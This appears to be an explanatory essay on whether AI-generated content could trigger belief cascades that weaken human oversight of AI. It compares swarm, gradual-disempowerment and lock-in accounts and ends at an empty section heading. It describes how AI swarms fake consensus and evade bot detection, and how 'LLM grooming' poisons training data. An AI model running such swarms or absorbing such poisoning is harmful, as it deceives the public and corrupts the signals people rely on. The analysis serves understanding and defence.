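# AI-driven belief cascades and the gradual loss of human control

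## What belief cascades are and how they could bear on human control

A belief cascade occurs when people, one after another, adopt a belief largely because others appear to hold it. Economists and legal scholars have used this idea since the early 1990s to explain fads, health scares and the sudden fall of governments. AI systems can now write posts and articles in almost any quantity, and a great many people get answers from the same few systems. The question is whether AI-generated content and answers could set off a rare but very large cascade that lasts long enough to weaken a society's oversight of AI.

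Five things would have to happen in turn:

1. AI content or AI answers start a cascade, or feed one already under way.
2. The cascade grows very large, far beyond an ordinary viral post.
3. The belief lasts after attention has moved on.
4. The belief concerns AI, or the people and institutions that oversee it.
5. Oversight weakens as a result, in a way that is hard to undo.

The sequence stops if any of its five steps fails. A huge rumour about a film star has the wrong subject, and a panic about a chatbot fails if everyone forgets it within a fortnight. If each step had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, all five would happen about 3% of the time. These odds are illustrative because nobody has measured the real ones, but even a small chance of something irreversible can be worth worrying about.

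### How copying becomes rational

The formal theory dates from two 1992 papers that show how sensible people can copy one another into a mistake. In one of them, *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992), a hundred people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be the better one, by 51% to 49%. Each person also has a private signal, which is evidence the others cannot see, and all the signals are equally reliable. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the one person whose signal favours A happens to choose first and goes to A.

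The second person works out from that choice what the first person's signal was. It cancels her own signal for B, so she falls back on the 51% and goes into A as well. She would have done so whichever signal she had, so the third person learns nothing from watching her and is in the same position she was. All hundred end up in A, although their pooled evidence makes it practically certain that B is better. If the second person had followed her own signal regardless, the third would have chosen B, and so would everyone after. Joining in is the right choice for her, but it deprives the rest of the queue of her information. Banerjee calls this harm a "herd externality".

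Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often information cascades lead people to the wrong choice in a simple case. By their definition, a cascade begins when a person's best option is to copy earlier choices, whatever their own evidence. In their model, people decide one at a time whether to adopt something, such as a new medicine. Before anyone has evidence, adopting is as likely to be right as wrong. Each person has a private signal that is correct with probability q, and sees what everyone before them chose but not why. Anyone whose evidence favors neither choice tosses a coin.

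If q = 0.7 and adopting is right, the first person, who has only a private signal, adopts 70% of the time. The second person can infer that signal from the first person's choice. They make the same choice if their own signal agrees, and flip a coin if it disagrees, because the evidence is then evenly balanced. After a first adoption, the second person therefore adopts with probability 0.7 + 0.3/2 = 0.85, so the chance that both adopt is 0.7 × 0.85, or 59.5%. Likewise, the chance that both reject is 19.5%. In the other 21% of cases, the two people choose differently.

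Copying starts with the third person. Suppose she has seen two adoptions and her own signal is unfavourable. She knows that the first adopter had a favourable signal and that the second probably did, though the second may have adopted on a coin flip. By Bayes' rule, the standard method for updating probabilities, there is still a 57% chance that adopting is right, so she adopts, as she would have done with a favourable signal. The fourth person therefore learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position she was. He copies too, as does everyone after him. If the first two people make different choices, their signals cancel and the third person decides as though she were first.

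| People who have chosen | Correct cascade | Wrong cascade | No cascade yet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.5% | 19.5% | 21.0% |
| 4 | 72.0% | 23.6% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 75.3% | 24.7% | under 0.1% |

Because every split restarts the process, the eventual share of correct cascades is the chance that a pair agrees on the right answer, q(q + 1)/2, divided by the chance that a pair agrees at all, 1 − q + q². That comes to:

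q(q + 1) / (2(1 − q + q²))

With q = 0.7 this is 1.19/1.58, or about 75%, so about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong answer. Someone who ignored everyone else would be right 70% of the time, so watching the whole queue adds only about five percentage points, even though the queue might hold millions of people's evidence. If people could see one another's signals as well as their choices, those late in a long queue would be almost certain to choose correctly. In *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, a review of three decades of this work, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) calculate that seeing only choices always yields less than half of that possible gain, and less than a fifth when signals are 70% reliable.

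A cascade of this kind gains no evidence as more people join it. Ten million adopters may be relying on the evidence of two, and in the model everybody knows this. One public signal, even one slightly weaker than a single person's private evidence, can therefore be enough to make the next person consult their own evidence again. Bikhchandani and colleagues give figures for a queue of 1,000 people whose signals are 75% reliable. With no public information, the chance that the queue ends in the correct cascade is 81%. An average of one release of public information over the whole queue raises it to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%. On this theory, a false belief held by an entire society should be rather easy to correct, which counts against fears of a lasting cascade.

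The theory also depends on particular conditions. In their 2021 review, Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that when people can adjust their actions finely to their own evidence, each action reveals some of that evidence and no cascade forms. A share button doesn't allow this, since people can only share or not share. The theory also assumes that the errors in people's evidence are independent, which fails when many people ask the same AI system the same question. Real people also rely on their own information more than the model predicts. *Learning Through Imitation* (2026) describes earlier laboratory work in which participants did so more often than was good for them, apparently only when their information conflicted with what others had done. This helps people who decide later, because the participants' actions reveal more of their evidence.

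In the Music Lab experiment of 2006, Salganik, Dodds and Watts let visitors to parallel online markets choose among the same 48 unfamiliar songs. Where visitors could see download counts, early leads grew, and success became more unequal and harder to predict. A later reanalysis found that popularity moved back towards how well the songs did when nobody could see the counts. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues repeated the design with 168,480 AI agents running on 13 language models in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026). When the agents could see download counts, their recommendations departed from their independent judgments about nine times as far as human downloads had, or about four times as far when the songs also appeared in order of popularity. The agent populations were also less able to correct themselves than the human ones.

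The comparison with people is rough, because the agents read titles and lyrics while the humans heard music. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of herding when the songs were ranked. The result is relevant to human belief mainly where agents' choices decide what people see.

### Saying what is safe to say

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) distinguishes information cascades, in which people follow a crowd because they know little themselves, from reputational cascades, in which people voice whatever belief seems dominant in order to win approval or avoid censure. For example, an official might endorse a report on a toxic spill although she knows of data that undermine it, which Kuran and Sunstein call knowledge falsification. She might then applaud an evacuation plan that she privately thinks is ludicrous, which they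 call preference falsification. Her listeners take both for sincere support, or at least don't discount them enough, so the next speaker faces more pressure to conform.

Most real cases mix the two motives. Kuran and Sunstein call the mixture an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems and the riskier it becomes to dispute. Some activists, companies and officials, whom Kuran and Sunstein call "availability entrepreneurs", deliberately trigger this process. Repetition helps them, because in experiments the article cites, merely repeating a statement made it seem more valid. One person repeating a claim can therefore have an effect similar to several people making it separately. Automated text makes this tactic cheaper.

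Kuran and Sunstein's best-known case is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built around a chemical waste dump, where they think alarm far exceeded what the evidence supported. They imagine a resident who thinks the press is overreacting. At first she finds neighbours who agree with her and sceptical editorials to read. As both become rarer, she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in, which leaves the remaining sceptics with one fewer ally. Kuran and Sunstein argue that if people dare not voice a doubt, over time nobody holds it. They think the resulting errors "may last indefinitely".

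That forecast is very different from the brittle cascade described in 1992 because people have a different motive for copying. People who copy because they lack evidence should change course when evidence arrives, but those who copy for fear of their neighbours may see the evidence and keep quiet. Bikhchandani and colleagues also say that conformity based on sanctions generally grows sturdier as more people conform, while an information cascade gains no strength from its later members. Even sturdy conformity can collapse. Kuran and Sunstein list "the persistence and sudden fall of communism" among their examples, and a consensus that depends on silence may have fewer believers than it seems to.

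These cascades can reduce alarm as well as spread it. Kuran and Sunstein write mostly about scares over minor risks, but they add that the same process can dampen concern about serious dangers. Either could happen with AI. A false scare might lead to more oversight, perhaps of the wrong things, while false reassurance would more likely lead to less.

### Passing a claim on without believing it

Social media platforms record what people share, which is weak evidence of what they believe. In survey experiments reported in *Shifting attention to accuracy can reduce misinformation online*, Pennycook, Epstein and Mosleh (2021) found that a headline's truth had little effect on whether people intended to share it, but a large effect on whether they judged it accurate. People can often tell true headlines from false ones but share on other grounds, including political loyalty. According to *Nudging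 Social Media toward Accuracy*, a headline's fit with a person's party predicts sharing much better than its truth does.

Many people who share an article have not read it. *Sharing without clicking on news in social media* (2024) covers more than 35 million public Facebook posts containing links, from 2017 to 2020. In about 75% of cases, people forwarded the link without clicking on it first. They did this more often with extreme political content and content that matched their own politics.

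Cascade size, the number of people who adopt or pass on content descended from one starting point, counts people who believe the content together with those who share it out of amusement, anger or loyalty. A post with ten million shares may have changed very few minds. It may still influence people who see it shared, since they cannot tell that a sharer never opened the link and may take the share as an endorsement. In the terms of the 1992 model, some people in the queue have acted without a signal, and those behind them infer that they had one. AI answers create the opposite measurement problem, because a person can adopt a belief from a chatbot and share nothing.

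### What losing control would mean

Collective oversight is the ability of voters, officials, courts, staff and outside experts to inspect, correct or stop AI systems. For example, a court can order a company to hand over test results, or an engineer can refuse to approve a release. Much of this oversight depends on what people believe. A regulator with full legal powers will make little use of them if ministers and voters are sure there is nothing to look for.

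Gradual disempowerment is a step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over human roles. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) as an alternative to scenarios of sudden AI takeover. They distinguish explicit control, which people exercise by voting or choosing what to buy, from implicit control, which exists because economies and governments cannot run without human work. They believe the loss of both could become effectively irreversible, and their argument does not depend on a belief cascade.

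Writers define "loss of control" differently. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) uses the term to mean something close to the slow erosion of human control, but notes that Meta focuses on failures in its own ability to understand and oversee its systems. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes the gradual scenarios for assuming uninterrupted technological progress.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a demanding standard for "hard to undo". Permanent disempowerment requires that people lose both meaningful influence and every realistic means of regaining it. Formal authority might survive this, with elections still held on schedule and ministries still open. A bad law falls well short of the standard if the next parliament can repeal it, but comes closer if it abolishes the agency whose findings would have prompted the repeal.

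*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that changes in belief could weaken human control through culture. It calls culture the entry point of disempowerment because that is where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In its account, distorted culture leads to distorted politics, which leads to poor regulation and faster adoption of AI, which distorts culture further. As evidence that this is already happening, the paper cites the effects of social media algorithms on elections and on trust in institutions. The size of those effects is disputed, and evidence that algorithms affect elections would not establish that they affect the oversight of AI.

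There are three views on how worried to be. The first is that AI could set off rare but very large belief cascades, and that these make up most of the danger. The second is that human control would erode slowly as AI takes over work and decisions, whether or not a cascade ever happens. The third, held by sceptics of both, is that persuasion is hard and that societies notice such changes and resist them.

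## The case that AI could set off rare and very large belief shifts

If people adopt beliefs because others seem to hold them, anyone who can fake a crowd of believers can start a cascade without first persuading anybody. The first view starts from the premise that AI makes convincing fake crowds cheap to produce. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) states this view most fully. The paper was written by 22 researchers and published in the journal Science in 2026.

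### Manufactured agreement

Schroeder and colleagues define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep their identities and memories, pursue a common goal while varying what they write, and adapt as people react. The accounts need little human supervision and can work on several platforms at once. Older botnets repeat a fixed script, so platforms catch them by looking for accounts that behave suspiciously alike. A swarm could be harder to catch this way because its accounts would post at different hours, use different slang, and have different profile photos.

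One operator could run thousands of AI agents. The agents would map who follows whom, pick out vulnerable communities and win followers with appeals written for each group. They could also test huge numbers of small variations on a message and spread only the ones that people responded to. Because the accounts cost little to run, they could stay in a community for a long time and gradually shift its conversation.

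The swarm creates the appearance of agreement, or "synthetic consensus". Accounts posing as hunters, students and churchgoers with no visible connection express the same opinion, and likes from other swarm accounts make it look popular. Schroeder and colleagues think people's opinions respond more to what their peers seem to believe than to evidence. They also point out that a crowd's judgment is reliable only when its members judge independently. A reader who takes a thousand coordinated accounts for a thousand separate opinions will badly overestimate how much knowledge they reflect. If she then passes the opinion on, she helps the swarm spread it.

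The 1992 queue model gives a rough idea of how few fake participants could set off a cascade, since two adoptions at the front of the queue are enough to make everyone else copy them. If both adopters are fakes whom everyone takes for real, and adopting is the wrong choice, everyone behind them always makes the wrong choice. When everyone in the queue is real and has a signal that is 70% reliable, about a quarter of cascades settle on the wrong choice.

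A little suspicion is enough to stop the false cascade. Suppose the third person knows that the first two might be fakes who adopt regardless of the truth. Once she puts the chance of that above about 9.5%, their two adoptions no longer outweigh an unfavourable signal of her own, so she follows her own evidence. But if the first two were real, she has also ignored what they knew. Schroeder and colleagues worry about this problem too. They expect people who realise how much online speech comes from machines to trust one another less, and some to retreat into private groups or fall silent. Some operators might even welcome exposure because it would have these effects.

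A swarm could also reach people through the AI tools they use. Schroeder and colleagues describe "LLM grooming", in which operators flood the web with fabricated text so that language models absorb it in training. Their example is the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites that few humans visit. If grooming works, the falsehood becomes a shared AI signal (one AI judgment shown to many people), and those people's errors are no longer independent.

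The outcome closest to a loss of collective oversight is that swarms might spread doubt about electoral commissions, courts or statistics offices until the public accepts "emergency" measures, such as postponing an election or rejecting certified results. That would weaken oversight of a government, and only indirectly oversight of AI. Schroeder and colleagues call all these harms conditional. They expect them mainly where platforms reward engagement over authenticity, and think growing scepticism and a return to accountable journalism could reduce them. They also concede that Russia's 2016 campaign on Twitter had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, but they think this shows the limits of operations that humans run by hand.

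### A simulated campaign

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator for such campaigns, which three of the same researchers helped to build. Some AI agents play ordinary users, called civilians, on an imitation social network. Others play operators, who post, comment and follow accounts under the private guidance of an AI manager. A campaign moves through ten phases, from reconnaissance to evaluation, and the manager can revise its guidance along the way.

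Each civilian has a number from 0 to 10 for each attitude under study. The main runs had 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. Olejnik and colleagues paired every run with a matching run that had no operators or manager, and measured the campaign's effect as the difference in how far attitudes moved. They ran 13 such pairs for each of two designs, one with two aims and one with a single aim.

| Aim of the campaign | Average shift, on the 0 to 10 scale | Exposures that changed an attitude |
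|---|---|---|
| Raise trust in Russia | 0.130 | 33.5% |
| Raise support for eating insects | 0.132 | 29.3% |
| Lower trust in public institutions | 0.336 | 90.4% |

Operators made contact with about half the civilians. The largest shift was equivalent to about 3.4 points on a 100-point scale, and it came with a wider spread of attitudes among civilians. It took one operator for every ten civilians, which would be five million fake accounts on a platform of 50 million people. A separate run with 100,000 civilians and 10,000 operators showed that the software works at that size, but provided no evidence about how far attitudes move.

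The simulator cannot show how far real people would move, because its designers wrote the rule by which attitudes change. After each exposure, a civilian's number changes by

persuasiveness × trust in the source × personal responsiveness × repetition × update rate × direction × confidence

A language model scores the post for persuasiveness, direction and confidence, and the other terms depend on how the researchers configured the run. Doubling the update rate would roughly double the shift. Olejnik and colleagues write that their results "do not estimate real-world persuasion".

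The rule also has no term for how many other people appear to agree. This gap matters more for the swarm argument, because synthetic consensus is supposed to work through apparent agreement, and these runs leave that untested. Each repeated exposure to the same post counts for less, but a reworded post counts in full as a new item, so the advantage of a swarm that varies its wording is built into the rule. The runs also did not produce much of a cascade. Civilians relayed little of the material, although about 43% of their measured posts touched on the topic by the end of the campaign against public institutions. The runs without operators have no comparable figure, so it is hard to say how much of that the campaign caused.

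A simulator of this kind is useful for practicing detection and finding out which assumptions matter, but evidence about people has to come from cases outside the simulator.

### A fake video and three fake polls

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, an X account posted a video, probably AI-generated, in which a man falsely accuses James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate, of abusing him when he was Talarico's pupil. In *Russia Launches Disinformation Campaign Against Talarico*, the partisan newsletter writer Shalev (2026) reported that someone had opened the account in September under a real man's name and photograph, that fifteen bots shared the video at once, and that a right-wing account with 185,000 followers then shared it. The real man said he was not the person in the video, as Lead Stories reported the day after the post in *FAKE Video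 Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026). Researchers at the network analysis company Graphika attributed the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers.

More than 850,000 people viewed the video in its first day, before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. By election day the count had passed 1.3 million, according to Shalev's *Putin's Fakes Hit Talarico* (2026). These counts may be too high. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg report, published four days before the Talarico video appeared, that Russian operators were using bots to inflate the counts on other fake posts. Even an accurate count would not show how many viewers could vote in Texas or how many believed the video.

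Almost 24 hours after the video appeared, the monitoring company NewsGuard asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Three of them repeated the falsehood: Microsoft's Copilot, Google's chatbot Gemini, and AI Overview, the summary that Google puts above its search results. AI Overview even cited pages that did not mention the matter. The Council on Foreign Relations article attributes this to a data void, a gap in which a new claim is circulating and no authoritative source has yet written about it. A sceptical voter who asked a chatbot about the video would have thought she was checking it, but a thousand such voters would all have relied on the same mistaken source.

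AI tools do better at other times. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports a test by NPR and NewsGuard in which popular chatbots mostly debunked false stories from China, Iran and Russia. They did better than search engines, though AI summaries above search results did worse. NPR's reporters judged the answers against NewsGuard's fact-checks (*We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, NPR, 2026), so fact-checkers had already dealt with these stories. AI tools are probably weakest in the first day or so of a new false story, which is a short period but also when a cascade starts.

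Talarico won two weeks after the video appeared, though it may have lost him some votes. Cobler (2026) reports in *Talarico flips Texas Senate seat in historic Democratic breakthrough* that he was the first Democrat since 1988 to win a Senate race in Texas, a state Donald Trump had carried by nearly 14 points two years earlier. Based on what has come out so far, the video and the fifteen bots behind it look like a campaign that people ran with the help of generative AI, which *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) distinguishes from a swarm.

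The fake polls are a purer case of counterfeit agreement, because a poll is a direct claim about what other people think. In August 2026 an unknown firm called Median Strategies published at least three, on races in Wisconsin, Nevada and Los Angeles, and then admitted that it had made up the results. Axios' *Synthetic everything is warping America* (2026) reports that a 21-year-old recent graduate was behind it, and treats the episode as part of a flood of AI-enabled fakery. Nothing in the coverage suggests that faking the polls required AI.

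The Los Angeles poll spread furthest. It put the mayor, Karen Bass, almost 12 points ahead, and she cited it as proof that her campaign was gaining momentum. *What to know about the fake election poll numbers* (Peoples, Thomson-Deveaux and Sweet, 2026) describes what happened next on prediction markets, where people bet on events. On Kalshi, the price of a bet on Bass rose from about 63 cents to 65 within fifteen minutes. On Polymarket, some twenty accounts bought thousands of contracts in her favour. Trading had been thin that week, so it took little money to move the price. But news organisations report these odds, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that voters and donors read them as a sign of how a candidate is doing. A made-up poll number can in this way move a market price, which looks like the judgment of people with money at stake.

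The Wisconsin poll showed Francesca Hong leading the Democratic primary for governor by 23 points, but she lost by half a point. Accounts of the poll's influence conflict. The Washington Examiner's *Fake polling firm says it published misleading report showing large lead* (2026) calls it viral and suggests it fed a false impression that she would win. Peoples and colleagues found that it drew little reaction and moved neither market. Hong was already the favourite, so the poll may have added little to what people believed. The New York Times and other major aggregators had left polls by Median, the firm behind the poll, out of their databases because it would not explain its methods.

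These cases are evidence that some steps in such a cascade can happen. AI tools used by very large numbers of people repeated a day-old fabrication, and an experienced politician passed on a fake reading of public opinion because it suited her. But neither case comes close to the cascade that proponents of the first view fear. Both fakes were exposed within days or weeks, and neither had anything to do with AI policy. The sample is also biased, since a fake that nobody exposed would not appear in it.

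### Why one rare event could outweigh the rest

Someone who accepts all these modest results can still hold the first view, by arguing from tail events. A tail event is an outcome far larger than the typical one, rare but able to dominate total harm. Flood insurers think this way, because a single bad year can cost them more than the previous twenty. Applied to belief, the argument goes:

1. Most AI-driven campaigns and errors change few minds, so their average effect is small.
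2. A few cascades grow enormously larger than the rest.
3. AI makes the largest ones more likely, by faking agreement cheaply and by giving millions of people the same answer.
4. In the coming years, societies will make some decisions about AI that they cannot easily reverse.
5. A very large shift in belief at the wrong moment could tip one of those decisions.

One rare shift could therefore account for most of the expected harm, so a small average effect is not very reassuring. Schroeder and colleagues do not frame the argument this way. Their paper mainly supports the third premise, and their emergency-rule scenario gives some support to the fifth.

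If a very large belief shift would do H times as much harm as all ordinary campaigns combined do in a year, it makes up most of the expected harm when its yearly probability is above 1/H. That threshold is 1% for a shift 100 times as bad and 0.01% for one 10,000 times as bad. Irreversibility lowers the threshold further. Damage that lasts fifty years is 25 times as large as the same damage repaired after two, so the threshold is 25 times lower.

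That test is suspiciously easy to pass, because nobody can measure H and anyone who picks a large enough value can make any nonzero probability sufficient. Philosophers call the extreme version of this problem Pascal's mugging.

A harder test for the first view is to compare cascades with the slow erosion of control that the second view describes. If both end in the same permanent loss, H is the same for both and only the probabilities matter. Suppose slow erosion has a 10% chance of causing that loss and a cascade has a 1% chance. The cascade is still worth preventing, but it accounts for only about a tenth of the danger, while holders of the first view claim it accounts for most of it. Their claim requires a cascade to be the more likely cause of permanent loss.

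AI content could weaken human oversight in five steps. The first is that it feeds some belief cascades, which it surely will. A resulting belief shift must then grow enormous, last, concern AI or its overseers, and do damage that is hard to undo. Even a 1% chance of all this over the next ten years requires substantial probabilities for those four steps, averaging about 32% each, given the ones before. A 10% chance requires about 56% each.

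Someone who takes this risk seriously can answer that there will be many attempts. If operators run 1,000 campaigns a year for ten years, each needs only a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for the total risk to reach about 1%. Experience could hardly rule out such a small chance, since 300 campaigns without a disaster would establish with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1% per campaign, which is ten thousand times higher than one in a million. The attempts are not really independent, though, because platforms and AI companies learn from the ones they catch. Experience also can't provide evidence for a risk this small, so the case for it has to rest on knowledge of how cascades grow and what stops them.

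One objection to this argument is that it applies equally well to the printing press, radio and television, each of which made very large shifts in belief possible when societies were making momentous choices. Schroeder and colleagues place swarms in the same history and credit print with helping the public challenge the authority of the state. Large shifts can therefore do good, and a fair estimate of expected harm has to subtract that good. A sudden wave of alarm about AI, for example, might bring in safeguards that years of argument had failed to secure. Defenders of the argument can reply that a parliament can relax an excessive safeguard later but may be unable to recover control it has lost. That reply works for ordinary safeguards but is weaker for emergency powers that a government takes in the name of safety and then keeps.

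The size of the possible harm alone is not a reason to fear AI more than television. The argument also needs evidence that AI raises the odds of the very largest cascades and that such a cascade would reach the people who oversee AI.

The same reasoning applies to remedies. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that openly labelled AI agents could answer a swarm's claims when platforms have verified the manipulation. They call this perhaps the most dangerous of their proposals, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. If a small chance of irreversible harm is enough to condemn swarms, it also counts against a state system for correcting public opinion.

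## The case that control erodes slowly without any cascade

Human control could weaken without any sudden change in what people believe. A company might let an AI system choose its suppliers because the system chooses better than the staff did, and a ministry might have AI draft its regulations because that takes an afternoon instead of a month. Neither decision involves deception, and each may be sensible on its own. But after enough such decisions, people may have little say in how the economy and the state work. Proponents of this view think humans are more likely to lose control this way than through a rare, enormous belief cascade, and that those watching for a cascade are focused on the wrong risk.

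### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit and colleagues think people get more of their influence from implicit control, which comes from being needed, than from voting or choosing what to buy. Payments for work have made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Most people have money to spend because somebody needs their work. If AI does that work more cheaply, the money stops going mainly to workers, and firms have less reason to make what people want.

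Humans could gradually lose control without any firm intending it. A company that insists on human review of every decision will be slower than a rival that doesn't, and it may go out of business. People also have less reason to train for a job that AI may soon do, so human skill can decline before the automation arrives. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer through shares or state payments while making a shrinking fraction of economic decisions. In the harsher one, AI outbids them for land and energy, and they can no longer afford necessities. The milder outcome would be easy to miss because economic growth would be strong.

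Governments need people too, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Troops can refuse to fire on a crowd, and a government that depends on income tax has to keep its citizens productive. If AI companies supply the revenue and AI systems do the policing, a government risks less by ignoring its citizens. The nearest existing case is the rentier state, which depends on income from oil or similar sources and tends to be less accountable to its people. Oil income doesn't always have this effect. Norway was an established democracy before it found oil and has remained one, although it still taxes wages.

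Elected politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to word them and what existing laws mean. An oversight board reviewing an AI decision might need another AI system to explain it. This reliance would weaken collective oversight even if public opinion about AI did not change.

The argument about culture is more speculative. Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas as competing for human hosts. An idea that ruins its hosts runs out of them, which has roughly limited how harmful ideas can become. AI systems could keep such an idea going without human hosts. The paper's early example is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and unrelated models now adopt the same manner after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly through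 AI systems.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between these institutions can do harm as easily as good, though people usually expect them to keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for example, spent decades using its money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Attempts to fix these problems can also backfire. Suppose automation eliminates most wages, and the state taxes AI companies to pay everyone an income. That addresses poverty, but citizens now depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depends on their taxes. If the state also regulates AI-made media to protect them, it gains power over what they hear.

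So far this is an argument about incentives, and nobody has measured how far the process has gone. Kulveit and colleagues propose some measures, including AI's share of economic output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI, and the share of popular content still created by people. People who hold the second view would watch these figures instead of viral posts. The forecast also depends on AI continuing to improve, an assumption that *Why do we need social singularity?* disputes.

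In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, insecure systems and economic disruption, build on one another and weaken a society's resilience until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

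In her account, slow erosion and a sudden event together cause the collapse. A belief cascade could be the triggering event, and the damage it did would depend on how much control had already eroded. Asking which of the two accounts for most of the danger would then make little sense, because preventing either one would prevent the collapse. The account from Kulveit and colleagues needs no trigger, so it competes more directly with the first view.

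A slow process at least gives a society years to respond, so anyone who holds the second view has to explain why people wouldn't use that time. Kulveit and colleagues say that anyone who holds back loses out to competitors who don't. Another possible reason is that AI gradually changes the beliefs people would use to judge what is happening.

### People and AI confirming each other's views

*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) describes a feedback loop that could slowly erode human control. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot what she thinks about rent control, and many others do the same. The company trains its next model on these conversations, and the new model gives her a similar opinion back. She takes this as independent confirmation and grows more confident, though nobody has learned anything new about rent control. Her firmer opinion then goes into the next round of training.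 The loop could end in lock-in, where a population confidently holds a belief that contrary evidence no longer changes.

In the formal version, one AI and N − 1 users all try to estimate the same unknown number. Everyone gets a new measurement each round, with some random error. The users tell the AI their current estimates and how confident they are, and the AI combines these and sends the result back to everyone. Two weights describe how much each side trusts the other:

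- λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's view.
- λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's view.

At a weight of 1, each side accepts the other's stated confidence in full, and at 0.1 it counts that confidence at a tenth. The error in the loop is double counting, because each user and the AI treat the other's view as new evidence when it already contains their own.

Consider some evidence that is already part of the AI's view. Each of the N − 1 users takes it in with weight λ₂, and the AI then takes it back from each of them with weight λ₁. One trip out and back therefore multiplies its weight by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If that number is above 1, the echo grows, and Qiu and colleagues prove that the group is certain to settle on a false value:

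(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

If the product is 1 or less, the group ends up at the truth.

With N = 101 there are 100 users, and weights of exactly 0.1 give 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, which is the threshold. Weights of 0.11 give 1.21, so each trip adds 21% to the weight of old evidence, and after fifty trips a measurement counts for almost 14,000 times what it should. New measurements arrive at a steady rate, so they can't offset this growth. A group can therefore lock in even though everyone in it discounts the other side's view by almost 90%. With weights of 0.09 the product is 0.81, and the repeated evidence loses weight with each trip.

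With a million users, weights of just over 0.001 would be enough for lock-in. This mostly shows that the weights can't plausibly stay fixed as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues accept this for people, who may care less about a poll of five million than about a talk with five friends. The same could be true of the AI. If it gives all its users together only as much weight as one person, then λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the number of users cancels out. Lock-in then requires λ₂ to be above 1, which in the model means that users trust the AI's view more than their own. Some people do treat a chatbot that way, but this condition is much stronger than a weight of 0.1.

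The proof also does not show how far the false value is from the truth. When 100 people make independent errors, the average of their estimates is typically off by a tenth as much as one person's estimate. The locked-in value depends mostly on estimates from the early rounds, so it could be quite close to the truth. For it to be badly wrong, many people would have to share an error from the start, which the model excludes by assuming that errors are independent. A shared AI signal could create such an error if it reached people before they had much evidence of their own.

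Several other assumptions are unrealistic. The users never talk to one another, and nobody notices the double counting. The AI absorbs everybody's beliefs in every round, whereas companies train models at intervals and on data they select. Qiu and colleagues say that fact-checking works against lock-in, as do AI abilities that don't come from human opinion, but they don't model either.

They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. The four topics included population decline and the legacy of the US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg. In each round the agents consulted an "authority", which was the same model summarising the agents' own beliefs. Opinions on the Ginsburg question began in two opposed camps, but after 200 rounds nearly all the agents held the same view, at about 0.9 on a scale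 from 0 to 1. The groups ended near one extreme or the other on all four topics.

These agents were copies of one model taking advice from another copy, so they may have drifted towards a leaning they already shared. Lock-in differs from ordinary agreement in that it resists new evidence, and the simulation did not test this because the agents received no new evidence about the topics. It shows that such a loop can erase disagreement among language models, but people are also influenced by friends, newspapers and past conflicts, and might behave differently.

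Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence about people in WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's GPT models over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in users' messages were, focusing on those related to morality, politics or religion. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and fall faster after each switch to a model trained on newer human data.

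Variety fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three model switches in the data, although the other measures didn't clearly agree for one switch. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures showed less variety after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary and say they don't know why the drops occurred.

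Variety of concepts is also a poor measure of variety of belief. Two people who ask about abortion from opposite sides bring up much the same concepts, so a group could discuss fewer topics and still disagree as strongly as before. The data can't show that anyone held a belief more firmly or rejected contrary evidence. Testing that would take experiments that follow people's beliefs over time.

### Errors that return through training

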